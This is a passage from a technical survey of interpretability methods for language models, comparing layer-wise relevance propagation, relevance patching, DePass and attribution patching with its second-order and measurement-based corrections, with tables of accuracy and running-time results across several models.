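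The patching effects are also hard to interpret. The average reward gap between the better and worse helpfulness answers was 6.4, so an effect of 30.31 from patching one block suggests that the patch did more than turn one answer into the other. The two answers contain different words, and swapping an early block's output across the whole text probably gave later layers a mixture of both. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the experiment shows that shares and patching effects can differ greatly, but not how often they do.

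### Relevance propagation

To credit early components, a method has to divide each late component's share among the components it reads. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does this one layer at a time, from the output backward. Researchers introduced it in 2015 to score image pixels. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to attention heads by stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the input.

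LRP calls a share "relevance" and requires every layer to conserve its total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = F$$

In a matrix multiplication, unit $j$ receives a sum of terms $x_i w_{ij}$, and the usual rule divides its relevance in proportion to those terms:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 10 and receives 6 from one input and −2 from another, the inputs' shares are 15 and −5. If it receives 6 and −5.9, the shares are 600 and −590. Implementations therefore add a small constant to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming this large. Bias terms also absorb some relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the input tokens' shares add up to exactly the logit only when all the model's biases are zero.

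The other operations in a transformer are not sums, and each needs a rule of its own:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Activation function of a neuron | pass all the relevance to the neuron's input |
| Normalisation | treat the scale as a constant |
| Gated MLP, where each activation is the product of two numbers | give half the relevance to each factor |
| Attention in CP-LRP (2022) | treat the attention weights as constants, so the values receive everything |
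| Attention in AttnLRP (2024) | give half to the values and half to the attention weights, then pass the weights' half back to the queries and keys |

The halving in the rule for gated MLPs corrects the double counting seen in the earlier toy case, where the derivative scores of two multiplied components summed to twice the output. Without it, a path through three gated MLPs would count eight times, and early components would look more important than late ones simply because more MLPs follow them.

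The two attention rules differ in whether a component can earn credit for directing attention. In indirect object identification, some heads contribute by changing the queries of the name movers, which then attend to the right name. Under CP-LRP, the queries receive no relevance, so those heads get no credit for this. AttnLRP does credit them, but it has to pass relevance through the softmax. If $z_i$ is an attention score before the softmax and $a_i$ is the resulting weight, its rule is

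$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big( R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k} \Big)$$

This rule doesn't conserve relevance. For example, two positions with scores of 1 and 0 have softmax weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If those weights have relevances of 3 and 1, the scores receive 0.08 and 0, so nearly all of the 4 units are lost. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by treating the softmax as if it had a bias term, since it outputs positive weights even when all the scores are zero.

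Neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP is better in every test, though the evidence comes mostly from scores for input words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both rules' scores with the effect of removing each word, in BERT models trained to judge sentiment. CP-LRP matched the measured effects better, and ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that insert or delete many words in order of their scores.

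Arras and colleagues tested whether the subject of a verb was among the two highest-scoring words when a model chose between "smile" and "smiles". For Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP succeeded on 88% of sentences and the constant-weight rule on 69%. For GPT-2 small, the constant-weight rule did better, succeeding on 74% of sentences compared with 71% for AttnLRP. The researchers could not explain why the ranking changed between model families.

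### Relevance coefficients in place of gradients

Under relevance propagation, a component's relevance is its activation multiplied by a coefficient $\rho$ that the rules produce during the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use this coefficient to improve attribution patching. They keep its product of a change and a rate, but replace the gradient with $\rho$:

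$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{contrast}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \rho_n(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Relevance patching (RelP) still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. To implement it, a researcher marks certain quantities as constants and then runs the ordinary backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation scale and the nonlinear factor in each activation function, and halved the products in gated MLPs. They used no special rule for attention.

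They compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object sentences in which the two names are swapped. The table gives each method's correlation with the effects measured by activation patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
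| GPT-2 medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching's estimates were useless, while RelP's were nearly perfect. Estimates for attention outputs improved little in most models, perhaps because RelP leaves the derivative of attention unchanged. RelP was weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. The evidence comes from only one task with three sentence templates.

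The rules for activation functions suggest a reason for the gain. A gradient is the slope of the function at the current point, whereas freezing the nonlinear factor gives the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point. In the earlier example of $F = \min(a, 1)$, attribution patching missed the effect of changing $a$ from 2 to 0. The line from the origin has a slope of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives −1, which is the true effect. If $a$ fell only to 1, the true effect would be zero, which attribution patching would give correctly, while RelP would give −0.5. RelP is therefore more accurate for some changes, particularly large ones toward zero, and less accurate for others.

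With a contrasting prompt, RelP's scores estimate a replacement effect and are also no longer shares of an output, even though RelP takes its coefficients from a method for dividing outputs.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. Results like this supported a common view that neurons are a poor unit for describing circuits.

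Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the gap depended on what researchers had counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the effects of all the neurons. They instead used the neurons' activations, before the output matrix mixes them. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which favors storing distinct information in individual activations rather than in individual entries of the output vector.

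They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" and not "has". For each template, they scored the components on 300 prompt pairs and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced every other component of the same kind with its mean and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs.

Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries. With integrated gradients as the score, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were still somewhat smaller than those made of activations. RelP eliminated this difference, using one backward pass instead of ten, so the apparent size of a circuit depends partly on the score used to find it. About 200 neurons recovered nearly all of the behaviour, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Activations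 were also much sparser than output entries in tests on two Gemma 2 models.

The figure of 200 describes only part of the mechanism, because the candidates were all MLP neurons and the attention heads ran as usual. Choosing between a singular and a plural verb is also a narrow task.

Arora and colleagues also ran RelP without contrasting prompts, which turns its scores back into shares of the output. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the top answer for five of the six groups, though the researchers chose the strength of each change. Across 50 similar questions,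 rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

### Tracing shares forward and backward

Other methods also go beyond direct logit attribution, but differ in how far they trace each share and in which direction.

ALTI-Logit, from 2023, begins with the same division of the logit among the attention and MLP blocks. It doesn't trace the MLPs' shares any further, so earlier components get no credit for what they caused an MLP to write. It divides each attention block's share among the token positions that the block read from, with the attention weights and normalisation scale frozen, then multiplies tables of these contributions across layers to reach the input tokens. The MLP shares and the input token shares together sum to the logit. In Arras and colleagues' test, ALTI-Logit was the best method on GPT-2 small, ranking the verb's subject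 among the two highest-scoring words in 87% of sentences. On Llama 3.2 1B, it did so in only 69%.

Ferrando and Voita (2024) introduced information flow routes, a method that produces a graph of the important connections behind one prediction. The method starts at the final position and works down through the layers. At each vector it measures how much each block or earlier position contributed, keeps the connections above a threshold, and continues only from those. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built an interactive program on this method and extended the scores to single heads and neurons. They report that it is about 100 times as fast as typical patching methods, because one forward pass supplies all the activations it needs. If a connection falls just below the threshold, everything further back along that path drops out of the graph.

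DePass, short for decomposed forward pass, works in the opposite direction. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the residual stream at one layer into parts, for example one part for each head's output and one for everything else. They then carry the parts separately through the remaining layers:

1. At each normalisation, divide every part by the scale from the original run.
2. At each attention block, move every part between positions using the original attention weights.
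3. At each MLP, keep every neuron's original activation, but divide the neuron's output among the parts according to how strongly each part matches the neuron's input weights.
4. After the last layer, multiply each part by the unembedding vector of the chosen token to get its share of the logit.

At every layer the parts add up exactly to the original stream. Unlike direct logit attribution, the method includes effects through later attention values and MLPs, but a head's score still omits its effect on where later heads attend. Hong and colleagues tested the scores by switching off heads and neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat on indirect object sentences and factual questions. Removing the top-scoring components lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by attribution patching or by activation size, and removing the lowest-scoring ones lowered it less.

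Carrying every component forward takes a lot of compute. Jantsch and colleagues avoid this by carrying the target backward. They called the method Dual Path Attribution in March 2026 and later renamed it Layer-wise Target Propagation. It starts with the unembedding vector of the answer and, at each block, adds the block's linearised influence on it. This gives an "effective target" at every position and layer. A component's share is the dot product of its output with the effective target, so one forward and one backward pass score all the components. The method also follows queries, keys and MLP gates, using AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax. By default, half of the credit in each block goes to the content that the block passes on, through attention values and the non-gate factor in MLPs, and half goes to the queries, keys and gates that control it.

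On 200 indirect object sentences, Jantsch and colleagues compared the scores of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the results of exact activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and 70% of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads with real effects, the rank correlation was 0.905. On prompts with long passages, the method took 129 seconds, compared with about 5,400 seconds each for activation patching and DePass.

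They also removed or restored heads and neurons in order of their scores, and combined the results into one number that is higher for better rankings. On factual prompts, their method reached 123.5 and attribution patching 81.4. On indirect object sentences, the figures were 86.9 and 84.4, but ranking heads by the size of their activations gave 92.9. That such a crude ranking did so well suggests that the test partly rewards restoring attention heads early.

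### Whether a correct total makes a score faithful

Conservation requires only that the shares sum to the output $F$, and a method's rules determine how $F$ is divided among the components. If each of $N$ components received a share of $F/N$, the shares would satisfy conservation but contain no information about the components. Conservation alone is therefore not a reason to trust the scores, though supporters of these methods often present it as one.

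You et al. show that even sensible rules can give arbitrary results. Suppose a network computes $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ for inputs of 2, 3 and 4, and a rule divides each product equally between its two factors. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$, the shares of the output of 24 are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both versions compute the same function, both sets of shares sum to 24, and setting any one input to zero reduces the output to zero.

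You et al. found the same disagreement in small trained networks that used attention without a softmax, where the queries, keys and values can be multiplied in either order. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show that the disagreement occurs in standard models. The order of computation is also arguably part of the mechanism, so an account of internal parts may reasonably depend on it. Even so, the shares of 6 and 12 don't correspond to any difference in what removing the inputs would do.

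Hong and colleagues ran a more practical test in DePass, comparing three rules for dividing a neuron's output that all preserve the total. They removed the top-scoring 10% of input tokens from factual prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat and measured how far the probability of the right answer changed. The average change was 80.8% when they divided the output with a softmax, 64.8% when they shifted the match strengths to be non-negative and divided in proportion, and 59.4% when they divided in proportion without the shift. The softmax identified the important tokens best, although it is the hardest of the three to justify in principle. If two parts match a neuron's input weights with strengths of 2 and 0, the softmax gives 12% of the neuron's output to the part that contributed nothing to its input.

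Conservation removes some errors. Arora and colleagues prove that halving the products in gated MLPs makes RelP's shares sum to the output, and this prevents the repeated doubling that would otherwise inflate the shares of early components. A wrong total can also reveal a programming mistake. But a method can lose much of the total and still rank components well. In Jantsch and colleagues' method, the softmax approximation absorbs about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer, and by the input the scores' sum differs from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size. The method's head scores still had a correlation of 0.80 with activation patching.

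## How far derivative scores miss the measured effect

Attribution patching would match activation patching exactly if the metric changed in proportion to every activation, but the softmax in attention breaks this condition. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that position is a sigmoid of its score relative to the scores of the other positions. Suppose this relative score is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the contrasting one. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of about −0.02.

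The gradient can also overestimate the effect. At a score of 0 the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that the same fall of 8 will change the weight by −2. The true change is −0.50, and an attention weight cannot fall by more than 1.

Researchers disagree about how common such errors are in attribution patching on real models, and about whether correcting them takes less compute than measuring the effects.

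### Important components that the gradient misses

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but that attribution patching ranks too low. They worried less about overestimates, because patching the highest-scoring components afterwards reveals those errors, but this check never reaches components far down the list. They found two common causes of underestimation, saturation and cancellation.

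Saturation causes the error in the example above. It mainly affects queries and keys, which feed directly into the softmax. The query-key fix recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the computation after it. In the example, it multiplies the true change in the attention weight, −0.88, by the derivative of the metric with respect to that weight.

For queries, recomputing the attention weights means combining the contrasting query with the clean keys, which takes about as much compute as the attention step of a forward pass. For keys, changing one key leaves the weights on all other positions in the same proportions to each other, so one number describes the whole change for each query. The time therefore grows with the square of the prompt's length, rather than with the cube, as it would if the weights were recomputed separately for every key. Correcting the scores for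 all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

A component's direct and indirect effects can cancel when they have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but is −5.0 for the indirect effect, an 11% error, the estimated total is zero.

To counter this, a method called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through layer 9. Blocking layer 9 gives an estimate of 5.0, and all the other passes give zero. Blocking the component's own layer always removes its effect, so GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 and gets 0.45. This is close to 0.5 only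 by coincidence, but the component no longer ranks last.

Kramár and colleagues call the combination of both fixes AtP\*. They tested it on the open Pythia models, which have 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest measured effects. If the fifth most important component ranks 3,000th in the estimates, for example, finding the top five takes at least 3,000 patches. The query-key fix reduced the number of passes that attribution patching needed for attention. The misses were a small minority, since they mattered much less when the goal was to find 90% of the top components instead of all of them. Results were only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of ordinary text than on matched prompts.

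GradDrop is harder to justify. It recovered some important neurons in Pythia-12B, but its extra backward passes increased the average compute needed. One of the three neurons it helped most had no direct effect, so the error in that neuron's score can't have come from cancellation between direct and indirect effects, though two indirect effects may have cancelled. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

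Even with both fixes, a researcher can't be sure that no important component remains far down the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the top 1,024 components and apply subset sampling to the rest, which gives an estimated effect and a standard error for each. For any threshold $\theta$, they compute

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\hat{I}(n)|}{s_n}$$

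where $s_n$ is the standard error for component $n$. A large $t_n$ is evidence that the true effect is smaller than $\theta$. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ for which this evidence is strong enough for every remaining component. Over a set of many prompts, computing the bound takes far less compute than patching 1,024 components on every prompt. It does assume that the sampling estimates are nearly unbiased, and interactions between components bias them.

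### How large the errors are

These experiments tested rankings but, as the paper acknowledges, not whether the estimated effects had the right size. Other researchers have since compared sizes, with very different results.

In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper cites as a sign that the estimates are about double the measured effects. But a weak correlation lowers the slope on its own. Together, the two figures imply that estimates and measurements varied by almost the same amount, so the errors were large but not necessarily in one direction.

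Later estimates were often much closer to the measured effects. In Llama-3.1-70B, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 between the estimated and measured effects of attention heads, and 95% of the top 20 heads were the same in both rankings. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the estimated order of the weaker heads was unreliable.

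Much of the variation depends on what the researcher replaces. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report these median errors, relative to the measured effects:

| What is replaced | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | not reported |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 32.8% |
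| Whole residual stream at one position | 45.4% | 42.1% |

A single head or neuron usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so the model's response is close to linear. Replacing the whole stream is a much larger change, so a derivative score is more likely to miss its effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' correlations mostly fit this pattern. To reduce such errors, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses gradients modified much as in RelP to choose which neurons to alter.

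The two rows for neurons describe the same intervention. A neuron's input determines its activation, so replacing either has the same effect on the model. But the derivative passes through the activation function only when it is taken with respect to the input. Scoring neurons after the activation function can therefore avoid most of the error without extra compute.

Sparse autoencoder features are even smaller components. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that attribution patching generally estimated their effects well but sometimes underestimated them, and that integrated gradients did significantly better. For about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found correlations of at least 0.9996 between derivative scores and measured effects.

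Even for features, the estimates hold only over a limited range. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared gradient predictions with the results of pushing features by different amounts. For pushes as large as a feature's highest observed activation, the predictions nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, they failed in most cases. Researchers who steer a model by amplifying a feature often use pushes this large, so a score that is accurate for patching may be wrong for steering.

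The accuracy of derivative scores also depends on the architecture. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the residual stream in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. They used the same perturbations and data for both models, so accuracy on one model is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

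### Adding second derivatives

Zhang and Wang derive the error from the Taylor expansion behind attribution patching, with the change $\delta$ and the Hessian $H$ now covering a single component's activation. If $\hat{I}$ is the attribution patching estimate, then

$$I - \hat{I} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L_3}{6}\, \lVert \delta \rVert^3$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes between the clean and contrasting values. The first term is the error from curvature at the starting point. The remainder $\Phi$ covers everything else, and its bound grows with the cube of the size of the change.

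A researcher can compute the first term without forming the whole Hessian. A backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating the gradient's dot product with $\delta$ gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The correction to add to the estimate is half the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$.

The same quantity provides a warning. The reliability score is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}|}$$

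which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A score near zero suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

A single correction can be too small or much too large when the activation moves a long way. The multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal parts and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each part:

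$$\hat{I}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\, g_k^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^\top H_k \delta \right]$$

where $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the gradient and Hessian at the $k$th starting point. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$. Two changes in an attention score show the difference:

| Change in score | True change in weight | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
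|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.92 |
| 2 to −4 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −2.07 | −0.88 |

In the first case, one step recovers little of the effect because the sigmoid is almost flat at 6. In the second, one step makes a fair estimate much worse. The reliability scores are 4.0 and 2.3, so both estimates would receive a warning, but the scores don't predict whether a one-step correction will help.

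### Results on 14 pairs of model and task

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters, using three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a later year to complete phrases such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17", and completing facts. The error is the average miss on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. For comparison, they averaged ten gradients along a separate path for each head, a form of integrated gradients.

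| Task and model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indirect object** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% | 6.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| **Later year** | | | | |
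| GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% | 24.62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.41% | 0.62% | not run | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | not run |
| **Facts** | | | | |
| Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |
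| Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |

One step lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on indirect objects, where one step more than doubled the error because the activations changed too much for a single expansion to be accurate. Three or more steps corrected the overshoot. GIM, which changes the backward pass through the softmax, did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons on this measure.

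The corrections can change which heads a researcher finds. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest measured effect on indirect objects, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. A one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

On factual prompts, five steps removed only 6% to 23% of the error, so curvature may not be the main cause there. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a single head's own path, and the multi-step correction should both converge on the head's measured effect as the number of steps grows. On the three models where both were run, they agreed to within about half a percentage point, but both were still off by 32% to 64%. On indirect objects in Pythia-410M, the integrated gradients error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. If both methods have converged, they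 have converged on something other than the measured effect. A mismatch between how the experiment calculated the estimates and how it measured the effects could explain this, and more steps would not remove it.

Zhang and Wang argue that the main source of error is the network's response after the patched component, so fixing the nonlinearity at the component itself can't be enough. This is plausible for attention heads, since a head's output enters the residual stream without passing through a nonlinearity. For neurons, their own results are evidence against it. Starting the derivative estimate after the activation function lowers the median error in Pythia-410M from 35.2% to 4.3%, while the one-step correction lowers it only to 11.7%.

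Their evidence against local fixes is that a neuron's own curvature barely correlates with the curvature of the whole network, and that a correction based on it gave errors above 750%. If a neuron's input is $z$ and its activation is $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2F}{dz^2} = \frac{dF}{dy}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2F}{dy^2}\, f'(z)^2$$

The local correction they describe uses $f''(z)$ but omits the factor $dF/dy$, which measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron. Without that factor, the correction would fail even if the rest of the network were linear.

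Zhang and Wang also compared their method with AtP\* on Pythia-410M. For heads, AtP\* lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the one-step correction lowered it to 1.0%. The comparison is not a good test of AtP\*, because they had to write their own version of it. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradients of components whose activation region changes, while the original blocks gradients through one layer at a time. They also scored head outputs, while AtP\*'s query-key fix applies to queries and keys.

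### Whether a correction costs less than a measurement

The strongest argument against second-order corrections is that they take more compute than measuring the effect directly. Once the activations are saved, measuring the effect of one head on one prompt pair takes a single forward pass. Correcting the estimate for that head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, and the five-step version takes five times as many. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients impractical for Llama-3.1-8B because ten steps for each of 1,024 heads require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching of the same heads would require 1,024 forward passes.

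They suggest sharing the computation across components by multiplying the Hessian by the changes in all components at once and reading off each component's part. But this no longer estimates the effect of replacing one component alone, because each part includes interactions with the other components. In the earlier toy case, $F = a \times b$ with clean values of 2 and 3 and contrasting values of zero. Replacing $a$ alone changes the output by −6, which attribution patching estimates exactly. The shared correction adds 3, giving an estimate of −3, which is a reasonable share of the lost output but not the effect of replacing $a$ alone.

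Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements of attention heads in Qwen3-8B, partly because they ran the measurements in batches and the products one at a time. The reliability score requires the same product, so in this setup checking whether an estimate was reliable took longer than measuring the effect exactly.

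### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Zhang and colleagues propose to measure a few components exactly and use what they learn to correct the rest. The method, GUIDED-AP, relies on errors being similar across components or across prompts. On one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and pick eight components at random from each.
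3. Measure these 64 components exactly and subtract their estimates to get 64 errors.
4. Add the median error to the estimate of every component that remains unmeasured.
5. Measure another 192 components exactly, choosing those with the largest original estimates.

The median works better than the mean because a few components have very large errors. If five errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, but the mean is 0.20, and shifting every estimate by that much would make the other four less accurate. The sample also has to include ordinary components. When the researchers calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

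They tested this on all the neurons in single MLP layers of three models with 9, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The baseline used the same computing time to measure exact effects for the neurons with the largest estimates, and left the other estimates uncorrected. GUIDED-AP had 11% to 26% less error than the baseline, with the largest gain on factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B. Some of the gain depended on numerical precision. When they scored the same Gemma estimates against higher-precision measurements, the gains fell from 17% to 26% down to 10% to 23%.

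Running times were also compared for indirect objects in Gemma-2-9B. The error here is the sum of the misses divided by the sum of the measured effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.23 |
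| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.10 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. GUIDED-AP was far more efficient, but attribution patching was already accurate to within 1.5%, and both GUIDED-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. GUIDED-AP therefore mainly improves the estimates of thousands of small effects, which matters much more for adding up or comparing many neurons than for finding the top few. On a third task, subject-verb agreement, measuring the 32 neurons with the largest estimates reduced the error to 1% in a third of the time GUIDED-AP took.

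The second version of the method corrects for the error in a component's estimate, which tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. For factual prompts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, without any measurements on the new prompts. The correction covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, so a small share of heads accounted for most of the error.

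A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the corrections often did not meet this condition and raised the error by 52%, probably because the researchers measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest, and the errors on those prompts were not typical. On subject-verb agreement, they could not establish that the corrections reduced the error.

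The initial measurements are also worthwhile only when the analysis covers many prompts. For 100 prompts, spending the same computing time on exact measurements was better in every setting, and for 1,000 prompts it was better in ten of twelve. Where the correction did help, the projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. The researchers also used the recurring errors to choose which heads to measure on each new prompt. In the settings where this helped, it broke even only after between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts, with 16 measurements per prompt.

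### When to trust, correct or measure

Measuring the effects of attention heads and whole layers exactly is often practical. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, measuring every head takes about a thousand forward passes per prompt pair, which can be run in batches. Whole layers are few enough to patch directly, and gradient estimates are least accurate for them.

Neurons and sparse autoencoder features are too numerous to patch individually, but gradients work best for these components. The evidence supports screening them with attribution patching, taking derivatives after the activation function, and then patching the top candidates. For queries and keys, the query-key fix is worth the small amount of extra computation. Kramár and colleagues recommend adding GradDrop only for single prompt pairs. A correction learned from exact measurements makes sense when the researcher needs the sizes of many small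 effects, or averages over thousands of prompts from one task. Second-order corrections for single components are hard to justify given their measured computation, unless someone finds a way to batch them that keeps each component's effect separate.

These results don't establish that one backward pass is an adequate screen for the largest models. The check on Llama-3.1-70B covered only heads, in one setup, and the neuron tests covered three layers per model, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A more decisive test would measure every head exactly in several models of at least 70 billion parameters, on a range of tasks that includes factual prompts. For neurons, it would measure the top candidates plus a random sample of those the screen rejected. If 3,000 random measurements turned up no large effect, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than one rejected neuron in a thousand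 had one. In a model with millions of neurons, that could still leave thousands of misses, so ruling out a few important ones would take a much larger sample. The test should also compare methods by running time, because some corrections are slower than the measurements they replace, which counting backward passes did not show.

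## Components that compensate for or duplicate one another

A component can produce the answer and still have a replacement effect of zero, because a second component also produces it or takes over when the first is replaced. More accurate estimates don't help, because zero is the correct value. The accounts of contribution differ most in these cases, over what a single number per component can mean when effects are not additive.

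### One example under every definition

Let the metric be

$$F = a + b - ab$$

with $a = b = 1$ on the clean prompt and $a = b = 0$ on the contrasting one. The output is 1 if either component is present and 0 if both are absent, so this is the earlier OR circuit written as a formula. Each component's score depends on the definition:

| Definition | Calculation for $a$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full model | $F(1,1) - F(0,1)$ | 0 |
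| Restore it to the empty model | $F(1,0) - F(0,0)$ | 1 |
| Derivative formula | $1 - b$, at $b = 1$ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | $\int_0^1 (1 - t)\, dt$ | 1/2 |
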